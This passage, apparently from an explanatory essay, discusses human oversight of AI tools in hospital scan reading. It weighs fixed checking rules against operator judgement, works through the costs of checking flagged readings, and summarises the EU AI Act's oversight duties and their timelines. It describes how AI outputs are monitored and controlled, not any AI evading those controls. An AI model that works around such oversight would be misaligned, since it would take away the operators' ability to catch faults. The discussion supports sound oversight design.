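These calculations take time and need figures that operators may not have. A hospital could instead adopt a fixed rule, such as "stop on any error" or "check anything flagged". With the original costs, "check anything flagged" gives the right decision for every flagged reading.

A rule also protects operators from their own expectations and from pressure to work quickly. If they must check every flagged scan, they can't skip one just because the reading looks right. Rules may matter most in unfamiliar conditions. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people without expertise or instructions seemed to rely on an algorithm more when its inputs differed from its training data. Managers can also find out afterwards whether staff followed a rule, which is much harder when the instruction is to use their judgement.

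Many errors are harmless, so a rule to stop after every error would sometimes interrupt work needlessly. An operator who stopped using the Annalise product over a code for an unfinished analysis would lose the tool for no reason. If a rule interrupts work dozens of times a day, people find ways around it, as the Therac-25 operators did with the P key. A defender of rules can reply that these problems call for better rules. The hospital could set a different response for each code, as the Annalise guide does. A rule for the Therac-25 could have allowed the operator to resume after a harmless pause but required someone to look at the patient after Malfunction 54, if the clinics had known what that code meant.

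Petrov and the Apollo 11 landing give only limited support for relying on judgement over fixed rules. A rule of aborting on any program alarm would have ended the landing, but Garman's list of alarms was itself a more detailed rule. Petrov did rely on his own judgement, but one success can't show how often officers in his position would be right, or whether the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

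In the scan example, following up some flagged readings without checking them is better than checking them all only if more than 80% of the unchecked readings are right. Suppose 100 "nodule present" readings have flags, and 68 of those patients have nodules. Checking all 100 costs 20. If the operator picks 50 at random to follow up at once and checks the rest, the cost is 26. If the operator can tell that some flags are probably false alarms, and so picks 50 readings of which 85% are right, the cost is 17.5. An experienced radiologist who knows which scanner causes the false alarms might exceed the 80% threshold, but someone who merely feels that a reading looks plausible probably wouldn't.

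A sensible compromise is probably to write rules for known fault signals and leave unforeseen ones to judgement. No list will cover everything, and the manufacturer's list for the data units on Qantas flight 72 was incomplete. For an unlisted signal, the default can be to stop if a mistake could kill someone and to check the output otherwise. Operators could take more care than the rule requires, but would need a second person's agreement to take less. That person should have the same information but not the same backlog of work.

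### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will make some of this a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, which include certain sensitive uses and regulated products. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. In the chest-scan example, the hospital is the deployer and the operator is a member of its staff.

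Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
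- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 lets the provider decide how people will detect anomalies. A monitor is one way, but the article doesn't require fault signals or confidence scores, or specify when the operator should disregard an output. A tool that let the operator override every reading but didn't show which ones were doubtful would satisfy the fourth point, though perhaps not the first or third. The Dutch official who saw only the word "suspicious" would have had a similar problem.

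The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital that deploys an AI system to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which would help it find earlier readings that a newly discovered fault might have affected.

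The deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think that the system, used according to the instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the rules) without undue delay. One flagged scan is unlikely to require this, since most flags are false alarms, but a confirmed fault followed by a run of flags might. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so a hospital needs its own rule for when to suspend the tool and who can decide to do so.

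None of these duties applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules would have taken effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices. The later date would apply to a chest-scan tool that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device.

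Some scan tools may be exempt from part of the rules even then. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and the same exemption applies to further units of the same model. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law protects people at least as well as certain parts of the Act, so that those parts can be limited. This could limit Article 14 but not Article 26.

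The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may be the hardest to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on providers, which does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital that gives radiologists two minutes per scan can lead them to over-rely on any tool. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists or that staff have read a warning about automation bias. To find out whether the oversight works, someone would have to give operators a mix of right and wrong outputs, with and without fault signals, and count how many of each they accept.
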